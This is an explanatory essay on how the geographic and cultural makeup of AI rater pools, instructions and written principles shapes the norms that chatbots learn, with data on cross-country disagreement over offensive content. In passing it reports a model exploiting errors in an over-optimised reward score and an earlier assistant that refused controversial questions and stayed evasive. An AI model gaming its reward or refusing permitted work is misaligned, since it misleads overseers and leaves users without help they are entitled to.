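# The geographic concentration of AI labelling and the portability of learned norms

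## How people's judgements become a model's norms

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge text. A rater is a person who labels or compares texts or model outputs for training or testing, and a rater pool is everyone whose judgements went into one dataset. Training on these judgements shapes what a model says, what it refuses and what tone it takes. Chatbots have users nearly everywhere, but the documented rater pools come from a few countries. Whether behaviour learned from one population suits another is a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

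Suppose a user writes that her father died on Sunday and asks for a few words of comfort, without saying whether she wants them to be religious. A reply that leaves out prayer and the afterlife can sound cold to people who would speak of God at such a moment, while one that mentions them can sound presumptuous or preachy to people who would not. Neither reply is false or dangerous. Staying vague or asking about her faith first is also a choice, and some mourners will dislike it.

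### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. People have written both sorts of condolence online, so a pretrained model can produce either, but it doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers train it to do so in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining.

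*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Laboratories have since changed many details, but the steps remain a good guide to the process.

OpenAI first had its raters write example replies to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to produce similar replies, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that the model usually learns only from the reply in each example, not from the user's message. If the example condolences all avoid religion, the model will tend to avoid it too, even though nobody wrote a rule against mentioning it. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* of the same course that text from stronger models has now largely replaced human-written examples. The tastes of whoever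 rated the stronger model may then indirectly influence the new one.

Raters also supply safety labels, which record whether they judge a text or output to be offensive, harmful or unsafe. OpenAI's raters answered yes or no to questions such as whether an output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice, mainly so that the team could compare models. The team had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The narrower questions still require a good deal of judgement. One of them was whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, and people may well disagree about whether one should mention heaven.

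A preference label is a judgement that one model response is better than another. Collecting these labels makes sense because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a simple choice between the two answers before training. Raters at OpenAI ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The label does not record the reason for a choice, so a rater who liked the tone of a condolence message and a rater who liked its theology produce the same label. It also records only that the winning answer was better than the alternatives shown. If both condolence messages were secular, the label holds no information about how a religious one would have been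 rated.

### The reward model

No one can read and rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model learns from preference labels to predict the score a response would get. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952: the probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. In symbols, with *r* for a score,

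$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Under the formula above, equal scores give A a one-half chance of winning, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction. The formula comes from assuming that every item has a positive strength and that A's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined, with each strength written as *e* raised to the power of the item's score. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made.

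Suppose raters compare many pairs of condolences and prefer the secular one four times in five. The odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39, so the best-fitting scores put the secular answer 1.39 points ahead. With the same prompts and code, raters with the opposite preference would put it 1.39 points behind. Lambert calls the rule "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Its standard form gives each answer a single score regardless of who is judging, which affects what happens to minority views.

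In the next stage, optimisation, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model optimised too hard for an approximate score ends up exploiting the score's errors.

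Training on people's judgements can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also acknowledged that the model had learned mostly the preferences of their own raters and researchers, rather than those of humanity at large.

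Developers have sometimes attributed a model's habits to the way people rated its answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an earlier assistant that often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper attributes this to raters rewarding evasive answers to harmful prompts. OpenAI's team noticed that InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions, and suspected that this came from the team's own instructions, which told raters to reward "epistemic humility". Neither team tested its explanation with a controlled comparison of different raters. If they are right, the first model learned its raters' preferences, while the second probably learned those of the people who instructed the raters.

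### Norms from written principles

Anthropic tried another source of judgements partly because of the evasive assistant. In AI feedback, a model produces the labels instead of human raters, usually by following written principles. Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained on human preference labels to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm. In their example, a user asks such a model for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it complies. They told the model to criticise its own answer against a principle, for instance by pointing out anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and then to rewrite the answer. They repeated this with randomly drawn principles and used the final versions as example answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on these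 AI labels for harmlessness together with human labels for helpfulness, and then ran the optimisation as before.

The method needed only about ten principles, which anyone can read. This makes it far easier to inspect than a method that relies on tens of thousands of preference labels, because nobody can read that many and work out their combined effect. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They thought a wider group of people should redevelop such principles, and that developers should adapt them to the place where a model will be used.

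The raters' background still matters when a model is given written principles. To apply a word like "unethical", the model must fall back on what it absorbed in pretraining and from the people who rated it earlier, so AI feedback can carry a population's standards forward without any of its members taking part. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from early debates about the method: human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and synthetic preference data has little noise but more bias. If that is right, a slant in AI labels will be consistent, and adding more labels of the same kind won't remove it.

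Cost has favoured AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback has become the default. Leading laboratories still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. Lambert notes that people outside these companies don't know how they balance the two in their latest models. This limits what anyone can infer about a current model from its human raters alone.

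Some developers now describe the behaviour they intend in a long behaviour specification. Anthropic released one for its model Claude in January 2026, called a constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic describes the text as directly shaping the model's behaviour, but warns that outputs might not always live up to it. A rubric, by contrast, covers a single prompt. It is a checklist of criteria against which a judge model scores each answer. A rubric for the bereaved user might include the line "offers comfort without assuming a religious faith", and the judge model would apply that criterion whichever population she belonged to.

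People put standards into a model when they write the pretraining text, rate answers, draft principles or instruct others. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that raters' judgements become the "human preferences" a model learns, while clients and project managers often decide which values take priority.

### Norms and portability

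A norm here means a standard of what may be said or done, as reflected in a model's answers and refusals. This definition leaves open whether a model holds values in any deeper sense. For example, a model that regularly consoles people without mentioning God has a norm of secular consolation, whether it learned this from a rater, a rubric or its pretraining text.

Portability is the degree to which a norm learned from one population's labels produces behaviour that another population finds acceptable. It can differ from norm to norm within the same model. A norm against helping someone break into a neighbour's wifi is probably portable, but a style of condolence may not be. Portability requires less than agreement, because people in the second population might have chosen a different answer and still find the model's answer acceptable.

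An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues provides evidence of portability in a very small case. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for raters they were trained on. But all five groups belonged to one team of about 40 contractors working under the same instructions, so the result concerns transfer between colleagues, which is a much easier test than transfer between populations.

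### Countries, languages and cultures

To run that harder test, researchers must decide what counts as another population. They usually care about culture, meaning shared values and expectations about what is proper. Culture is hard to record on a form, so studies tend to record country or language instead. Either can group together people with different norms. Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and rural Guatemala, so testing a model in Spanish does not show which place its answers suit. Nigeria has large Muslim and Christian populations, who would console a mourner in different words. A model can also write a language fluently while following norms from somewhere else.

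A rater's country can be defined by birth, residence or nationality. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed safety datasets that recorded raters' origins in different ways. Where they had a choice, they preferred country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence, since a recent immigrant may not have taken on local values. They trusted nationality less than country of birth, because a rater with two passports may report the one that earns better pay on a crowdwork platform.

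Such studies often use the World Values Survey to link countries to values. The survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and other subjects since 1981. It has reached over 120 countries, which hold almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to draw a map that places each society by its average answers rather than its geography. The 2023 version covers 111 countries or societies, according to a release on idw, a German science news service.

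The map has two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular values and measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the account that accompanies the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). Traditional societies also tend to stress deference to authority and to reject divorce and abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Societies near the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those near the self-expression end give more weight to individual freedom and tolerance of minorities. The two condolences would probably divide countries mainly along the traditional-secular axis.

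Splitting both axes at zero gives four groups of countries, the cultural quadrants, which Saakyan and colleagues number as follows.

| Quadrant | Religion and authority | Security and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| I | Secular | Self-expression |
| II | Secular | Survival |
| III | Traditional | Survival |
| IV | Traditional | Self-expression |

To illustrate what the grouping can pick up, Saakyan and colleagues chose a comment from their data that opens with "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to wise up. None of the eight raters from quadrant I labelled it harmful, while all five from quadrant IV did. Thirteen people's labels on one selected comment prove little about two quarters of the world.

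A long-standing objection to such maps is that they oversimplify cultures. The World Values Survey invites this objection by stating that human belief systems "boil down" to these two dimensions. Inglehart and Welzel report that the axes explain over 70% of the variance between countries on ten indicators. That is a strong result about national averages, but it does not measure how far people within a country differ from one another. A devout family in a secular country would still want the religious condolence. Dividing the map at zero adds another distortion, since two countries on either side of the line may be close together while members of one quadrant lie far apart. Saakyan and colleagues note that Confucian and Orthodox European societies can share a quadrant and still differ substantially.

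Critics also say that the map is essentialist, meaning that it treats a culture as a fixed nature shared by all its members, and that it stigmatises developing countries. The publisher, World Values Survey, again supports their case by describing the general movement towards secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", which ranks the quadrants as well as sorting them. One can use the map to judge a model's norms without accepting this ranking. Saakyan and colleagues concede that the division is reductionist but defend country-level stand-ins as a pragmatic place to start. That seems a fair defence when the purpose is to notice that a rater pool has nobody from a whole region of the map, but it is a poor one for guessing what a particular mourner in Manila would like to hear.

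## Finding out who did the labelling and under whose instructions

Noticing that a rater pool has nobody from a whole region of the cultural map requires a record of who was in the pool. For the best-documented models, that record is a short demographic survey in an appendix to the developer's paper. The main surveys date from 2020 to 2023, and small details of how a developer ran its survey can change what the percentages mean.

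### The InstructGPT survey

OpenAI hired its team of about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of respondents were Filipino by nationality, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe account for 5% each.

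These percentages are consistent with 18 people having answered the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. One more Filipino respondent would have raised the Philippines' share by about four percentage points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the nationalities of the other contractors, who made up more than half the team.

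A separate question asked about ethnicity, and respondents could evidently choose several answers, since the shares add up to more than 100%. Ten of the 19 respondents (52.6%) chose Southeast Asian, but the Philippines, with four people, is the only Southeast Asian country among the nationalities. The list had no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian raters may well have picked Southeast Asian as the closest option. Together with the four Filipinos, they would account for nine of the ten. The Philippines is mostly Catholic and Bangladesh mostly Muslim, so a single label for both hides a difference that could easily affect how someone rates a message of condolence.

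Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, but the published survey results cover nationality, not residence. The team may have known from its hiring records where the raters lived. Going by nationality alone, seven of the 18 respondents were American or Filipino, so the description fits most of them only if Bangladesh counts as part of Southeast Asia.

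*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an article about whose culture and values this kind of training reflects, reports the survey's finding that "the largest ethnic group" was Southeast Asian, at 52.6%. This is an accurate report of the answers about ethnicity, but it does not show what share of OpenAI's contractors lived in Southeast Asia, or even what share came from there.

### Other documented pools

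OpenAI had run a similar survey for an earlier project on summarising text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the 21 respondents as more likely to be white and American, although 30% of them were Filipino. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the people who did the labelling for Anthropic's first assistant. A companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), covers the people Anthropic paid for red teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful answers). *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives details of the raters for DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow. Of these projects, only OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, who wrote and rated conversations for anyone to use, as *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) explains.

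| Pool | Location or nationality | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarisation | 30% Filipino; more likely to be American | 21 survey replies |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | About 40 raters, 19 survey replies |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | Mechanical Turk raters in the US, plus Upwork hires | About 20 people supplied about 80% of the data |
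| Anthropic, red teaming | US | 324 people, 79% white |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | UK residents with English as their first language | 81% white |
| OpenAssistant | Open to volunteers online; mostly English and Spanish messages | 89% male, median age 26, from 270 survey replies |

English connects all these pools more closely than any one country does. DeepMind required it as a first language, and over 96% of OpenAI's InstructGPT data was in English. OpenAssistant's dataset covers 35 languages, but English dominates because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. Spanish comes second because well-known people in the Spanish machine-learning community publicised the project, so its rank is very weak evidence of whether a given volunteer lived in Madrid or Guatemala.

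Anthropic tried widening its pool to international raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks and not a systematic study. It usually checked raters by reading what they wrote in their conversations with the model and judging how sophisticated and varied the writing was. This is a reasonable way to find people who will hold interesting conversations in English, but it would also tend to exclude people with sound judgement and weaker English, who are more common outside the US.

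### People and labels

A demographic survey counts each person once, but some raters supply far more labels than others. Anthropic found early on that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of its data. The three parts of its dataset contain about 162,000 comparisons. If the same 20 people had kept up that share, each would have made about 6,500 comparisons on average.

How Anthropic paid its raters affected whose choices counted. It came to rely on about 30 regular raters, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk raters usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They were paid per task, which rewarded speed, while Upwork raters could earn an hourly wage. OpenAssistant didn't pay its contributors, but a small number of enthusiasts still supplied a large part of its data, and the project warns that their values and interests are probably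 over-represented. Most of OpenAI's comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so there was usually no second opinion to compare with an unusual one.

Nobody can correct for this by weighting the survey, because the surveys were anonymous and Anthropic did not link raters' demographic answers to their labels. The red-teaming paper says this prevented the researchers from studying whether people's backgrounds affected the attacks they tried. The anonymity protects raters' privacy, but it means even the developer cannot say how many labels came from, for example, people over 50 or people born abroad.

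### What two audits found

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how well research papers on language technology describe the people who rate their data. They collected papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the field's main venues with terms such as "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details about each labelling task. The final collection covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

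| Detail given for a task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Raters' country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Raters' education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Usable labelling guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |

Papers reported the raters' country of origin for only 56 of the 1,901 tasks in the later period. The figure for residence overstates how often papers gave it directly, because the model was told to accept indirect clues, such as a mention that the raters worked at an American university. Many of these tasks don't need such details. A rater's birthplace matters little when the task is to find drug names in a medical text. But it matters a good deal for subjects such as hate speech, bias and humour, and papers on these subjects did not report systematically better overall.

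The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs several of the venues, introduced a checklist in 2022 that asks authors to reflect on such matters. Reporting was already improving and continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate benefit from the checklist. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than papers that used people to build a dataset.

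These percentages call for some caution. The model made mistakes, matching the agreed human answers 79.9% of the time on a test set of 72 tasks, about as often as two people matched each other. Few papers give a country of origin, so agreement on that item is hard to measure. The choice of papers probably makes reporting look better than it is, because authors who mention human raters in an abstract are likely to say more about them. The percentages also exclude unpublished work inside companies.

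The other audit covers safety datasets. Saakyan and colleagues followed citations from prominent datasets and searched the major conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". From 1,062 candidate records, they found eight studies that gave both demographic and geographic information about raters. Saakyan and colleagues take this as a sign of a systemic lack of reporting. A keyword search also turns up papers that contain no ratings, so the result should not be read as eight safety datasets out of 1,062.

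Datasets that report where their raters come from can still draw on a narrow pool. In NLPositionality, a hate-speech dataset and one of the eight, 97% of raters belonged to a single cultural zone. Across all eight, raters from quadrants II (secular, survival) and IV (traditional, self-expression) were scarce. Only two datasets recorded country of birth, residence and nationality together, and none balanced its raters by both culture and demographics.

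Good reporting on labellers takes only a paragraph or two. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on online attacks in Southeast Asia. Haber's team hired 14 raters through Upwork. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to give a nationality. All lived mainly in their country of nationality. The paper also gives the raters' ethnicities, languages, genders and ages, and the number of raters who labelled each comment.

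### Why the trail runs cold for current models

A supplier's name is a poor guide to where labels come from. Upwork supplied part of an OpenAI team that spanned at least ten nationalities, red teamers in the US for Anthropic, and a mostly Indonesian team for Haber and colleagues. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the raters' norms just from knowing which marketplace a developer used.

Who does the labelling has also been changing, at least in published research. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the share of tasks using crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts or hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Over the same period, the share with highly expert raters rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. A move towards experts could widen or narrow the geographic range of a pool of raters, depending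 on where developers look for them. But because of this shift, readers can't safely assume that the raters behind a recent dataset were anonymous people doing small tasks online.

Users are another possible source of labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the diversity of feedback improved significantly once OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, because users in 193 countries could respond to its answers. But users who can respond may not do so, and a company need not train on every response it receives. Open participation also may not produce a diverse group of contributors. Anyone interested could join the project described in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, yet 89% of those who answered its survey were men. To judge whether user feedback has spread influence more widely, it would help to know how many usable labels came from each country.

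In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues still took their examples of geographically homogeneous labeller pools from papers published in 2022. These older pools help explain how concentration comes about, but they are weak evidence about which countries supplied the labels for a model released this year, especially as outsiders don't know how much its developer relied on human raters, if at all.

### Instructions

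Knowing every rater's country would not settle whose norms the labels reflect, because raters follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters' preferences depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on being paid for the work. The researchers also answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project. When raters labelled data for training, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. For example, a rater might compare two answers to a request for a risky home remedy, one that explains it in full and one that declines and suggests a doctor. Without any change in personal opinion, the rater could properly choose the full explanation under the first rule and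 the cautious answer under the second.

Instructions can also counteract labellers' local assumptions. OpenAI told raters that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. The same instructions counted promoting illegal activity as harmful, but the published excerpt doesn't specify whose law applies.

OpenAssistant's guidelines define hate speech as prejudice against a group protected by law in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country. A volunteer's home law could therefore add protected groups but not remove any protected in the other three countries. The guidelines also tell volunteers not to rank replies by personal beliefs, so someone who finds secular condolences cold is supposed to set that reaction aside and ask which reply best serves the request.

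The project then merged several volunteers' rankings into one. If two volunteers put a secular condolence first and a third prefers a religious one, the merged ranking favours the secular one and no longer shows the third volunteer's view. The OpenAssistant team reports that its trained models' outputs were highly consistent with the guidelines. This would be expected if the people who write guidelines have real influence, though the team did not train a comparison model under different guidelines.

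Instructions don't fully determine how people label. Haber and colleagues trained their 14 raters to apply detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs. Three raters judged each comment. On the basic question of whether a comment contained an attack, all three agreed only 49.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement is presumably error, but raters also have to interpret the guidelines, and they do so with their own sense of what an insult is.

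OpenAI's customers had some influence as well, since they supplied about 26,600 of the roughly 33,200 prompts for the reward model. For much of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. A Filipino rater may have firm views on how to console a widow in Manila, but those views reach the model only if somebody submits a prompt that calls for them. Raters generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked, and sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they couldn't read.

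### Screening and pay

Developers also select labellers by their judgement. OpenAI's researchers compared candidate labellers' work with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive content (anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings) and ranking answers. They applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both, and also scored candidates on their own answers to sensitive prompts.

A candidate whose idea of an offensive remark differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to get the job. The four Filipinos in the survey had passed this test, so they were not a representative sample of Filipinos, and their views may have been closer to OpenAI's than other Filipinos' views were. OpenAI wanted some breadth among its labellers but could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying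 sensitive speech.

OpenAI also hired raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. This counts against the idea that screening created an unusually uniform group. It doesn't show that screening was harmless, because people who sign up with the same suppliers may already be similar. A better test would compare the candidates OpenAI accepted with those it rejected, especially on texts about religion, sex or politics.

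Pay gives raters a further reason to adopt the client's view. On crowdwork platforms, clients commonly admit only workers with a good record. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that clients typically require 95% of a worker's previous jobs to have been accepted. A worker whose batch of labels is rejected may therefore lose future jobs as well as the fee, so when a question has no obvious answer, it is prudent to guess what the client would say. This is an inference from the incentives, and it would apply less to contractors who know their client and can ask questions. Of the 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 said they received fair pay, and all 19 said the instructions were clear.

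This fits what Ziems and colleagues say, citing 2020 research by Miceli and colleagues: clients and project managers often set the priorities. Volunteers face a different pressure. OpenAssistant awarded points and published leaderboards, and contributors could gain points when others ranked their replies highly and lose points when others voted them down. That would have encouraged people to write what other volunteers liked, and most of the volunteers who answered the survey were young men.

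### Anthropic's looser approach

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic largely let the raters for its first assistant use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It did not drop anyone for disagreeing with its researchers. When it checked later, raters and researchers had agreed on only about 63% of choices, where chance would give 50%. The team had hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

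This freedom had limits. Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful", chose its regular raters partly for their writing, and discussed difficult cases with them on Slack. But raters could still use their own judgement, rather than a set definition, to decide whether a joke about priests was harmful.

Where raters come from matters more when their instructions are loose. If people apply their own idea of harm, a dataset from American raters will contain mostly American ideas of harm, and replacing those raters with Indonesians could change it considerably. Under strict instructions the same replacement should change less, because both groups are trying to apply somebody else's definition, and the nationality of the people who wrote that definition matters more. A list of raters' countries is therefore most informative alongside the instructions, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found usable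 guidelines for only about two tasks in five.

The 63% figure does not measure how much of the disagreement came from different values. Some raters may have been careless or in a hurry, and Anthropic admits it did not expect them to check facts thoroughly. They often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Without repeated labels from the same raters, or their reasons for choosing them, it is hard to tell a difference in norms from a mistake.

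### From raters to authors

AI feedback shifts more influence from labellers to the people who write the principles, because a model applies those principles in place of human raters, who would bring their own views to the task. At Anthropic the shift was only partial at first, since human raters still judged helpfulness.

Long behaviour specifications and rubrics extend the same shift to tone and style. In the case of the bereaved user, whoever writes a rubric line specifying comfort "without assuming a religious faith" decides the matter before any rater sees a reply. Someone in Lagos who disagrees would need to persuade that writer, and joining the rater pool would not help much.

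Using a written document instead of raters can increase geographic concentration. OpenAI's small team included people from Bangladesh, Colombia and Zimbabwe, even if its instructions and screening limited what they could contribute. A few people writing a document in one company's offices may have no such geographic range. They can consult people elsewhere, and some developers have asked the public for input, but using a document does not by itself involve anyone else.

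If the developer publishes the rubric, the critic in Lagos can at least find the norm of secular consolation in it and object. The critic would still have to ask whether the people who wrote it had good grounds for that norm, just as one would with a rater's judgement.

Finding out where AI labels came from requires different records. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a model as a rater report its exact version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings and how they validated the results. To judge cultural fit, it would also help to know who wrote the principles and who rated the data that trained the judge model. Even the developer may find it hard to learn who rated that data if it bought the judge model from another company.

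## Measuring disagreement over offensive and harmful content

A rater's country matters to users elsewhere only if people there would have labelled the same material differently. Several research teams have tested this by having people in different countries judge the same comments, chatbot conversations or images. They found differences between countries, but differences between individuals were larger in the studies that allow a comparison.

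### Harshness and ordering

Two populations can disagree because one rates everything more harshly, or because they rank the items differently. In an invented example, three populations score three remarks from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive), and each wants a filter to block any remark it scores 2 or higher.

| | Swearing at a referee | Joke about a saint | Mocking someone's age |
|---|---|---|---|
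| Population A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Population B | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Population C | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A filter that has learned A's scores will block only the remark about age. B's scores are all 0.8 higher, so B wants the joke blocked too. Lowering the filter's cut-off from 2 to 1.2 does this without new labels. C wants only the joke blocked. No cut-off on A's scores can do that, because A finds the remark about age worse than the joke, so the developer would have to learn C's scores.

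In symbols, country *c*'s average rating of item *i* is

$$m_{ci} = a_i + h_c + d_{ci}$$

where *a* is the item's average across all countries, *h* is the country's general harshness, and *d* is its particular reaction to that item. A shifted threshold can correct for *h*. It cannot correct for *d* once *d* is large enough to change the order of the items. The studies below differ in which of the two they can detect.

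### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The largest of these studies, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which it grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The full set contained 4,554 comments in English, and at least three people from every region rated each one.

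The team's companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), reports each region's average rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), at 0.80 each, and highest in Latin America (1.13) and the Arab countries (1.19). The regions therefore differed in how harshly they rated by at most 0.39 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the ratings.

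Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but with about 150,000 ratings even a small difference can be statistically significant. The three pairs without a significant difference were Western Europe and North America; sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian cultural sphere (India and Singapore); and Oceania and the Sinosphere. Equal averages do not prove shared norms, because New Zealanders and Vietnamese people, for example, could arrive at the same average by objecting to different comments.

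The choice of comments probably inflated the disagreement. Davani and colleagues took half of them from comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. Another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and these caused even more disagreement than the first half. The remaining 10% expressed moral sentiments. They also included five plainly inoffensive comments as a check and removed anyone who failed it, so the study cannot show how much regions agree on easy cases.

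Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The individual share reflects carelessness and personal habits in using a five-point scale, as well as values. Agreement was low even within regions. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Latin American raters scored 0.13 with one another and 0.11 with everyone else. In the Sinosphere, both figures were 0.09.

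Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. The F-statistic, which compares differences between regions with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. A shared definition therefore seems to reduce regional differences but not remove them, which is consistent with instructions only partly replacing raters' own norms.

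Results for single countries call for more caution than regional results. Raters in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina gave average offensiveness ratings above 1.2, while those in China averaged below 0.6. Davani and colleagues could not tell whether the Chinese result reflected local norms or an unusual group of raters. Across all 21 countries, cultural similarity to the US did not significantly predict offensiveness ratings, but when China was excluded, raters in countries more similar to the US gave significantly lower ratings.

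A few comments split the regions in ways that would be hard to predict from geography. One was a sarcastic call for Donald Trump's supporters to defend a "child predator Christian". Most raters in Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian cultural sphere found it offensive, while most in North America, Western Europe, the Arab countries and the Sinosphere did not. Each region had only a handful of raters, so replacing one or two of them could have reversed its result.

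### Moral concern and the limits of mediation

After rating the comments, participants completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Care means sparing others emotional and physical harm, and purity means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. Davani and colleagues wanted to know whether people in different regions rate comments differently partly because they hold these concerns to different degrees.

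They tested for such a pathway with a three-step mediation analysis. The first step checked whether region predicted the offensiveness ratings, which it did. The second checked whether region predicted each of the six moral concerns, and it predicted them all. The third used a model containing both region and the concern to estimate how much of the regional difference the concern accounts for. Only care and purity showed a significant effect. Their absolute estimates were 0.034 and 0.007, which look small beside the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regions.

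People who scored higher on care or purity generally rated comments as more offensive. The Sinosphere showed the opposite pattern, which the team attributes to the Chinese data. Excluding China raised the Sinosphere estimates to 0.043 and 0.015.

If care had been equally strong everywhere, or had not predicted ratings once the model included region, it could not have explained the regional differences. The analysis found neither, but this is weaker evidence for the explanation than either result would have been against it, because nobody randomly assigned people to a region or a level of care. Something else, such as a religious upbringing or a habit of choosing the strong end of any scale, might raise both a person's care score and their offensiveness ratings.

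The raters answered the moral questions after reading 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which may have affected their answers. The team also tested each concern separately, so part of the link between care and the ratings could be due to another concern. The data are therefore consistent with care and purity explaining some of the regional difference, but they do not show that ratings would change if people came to care more.

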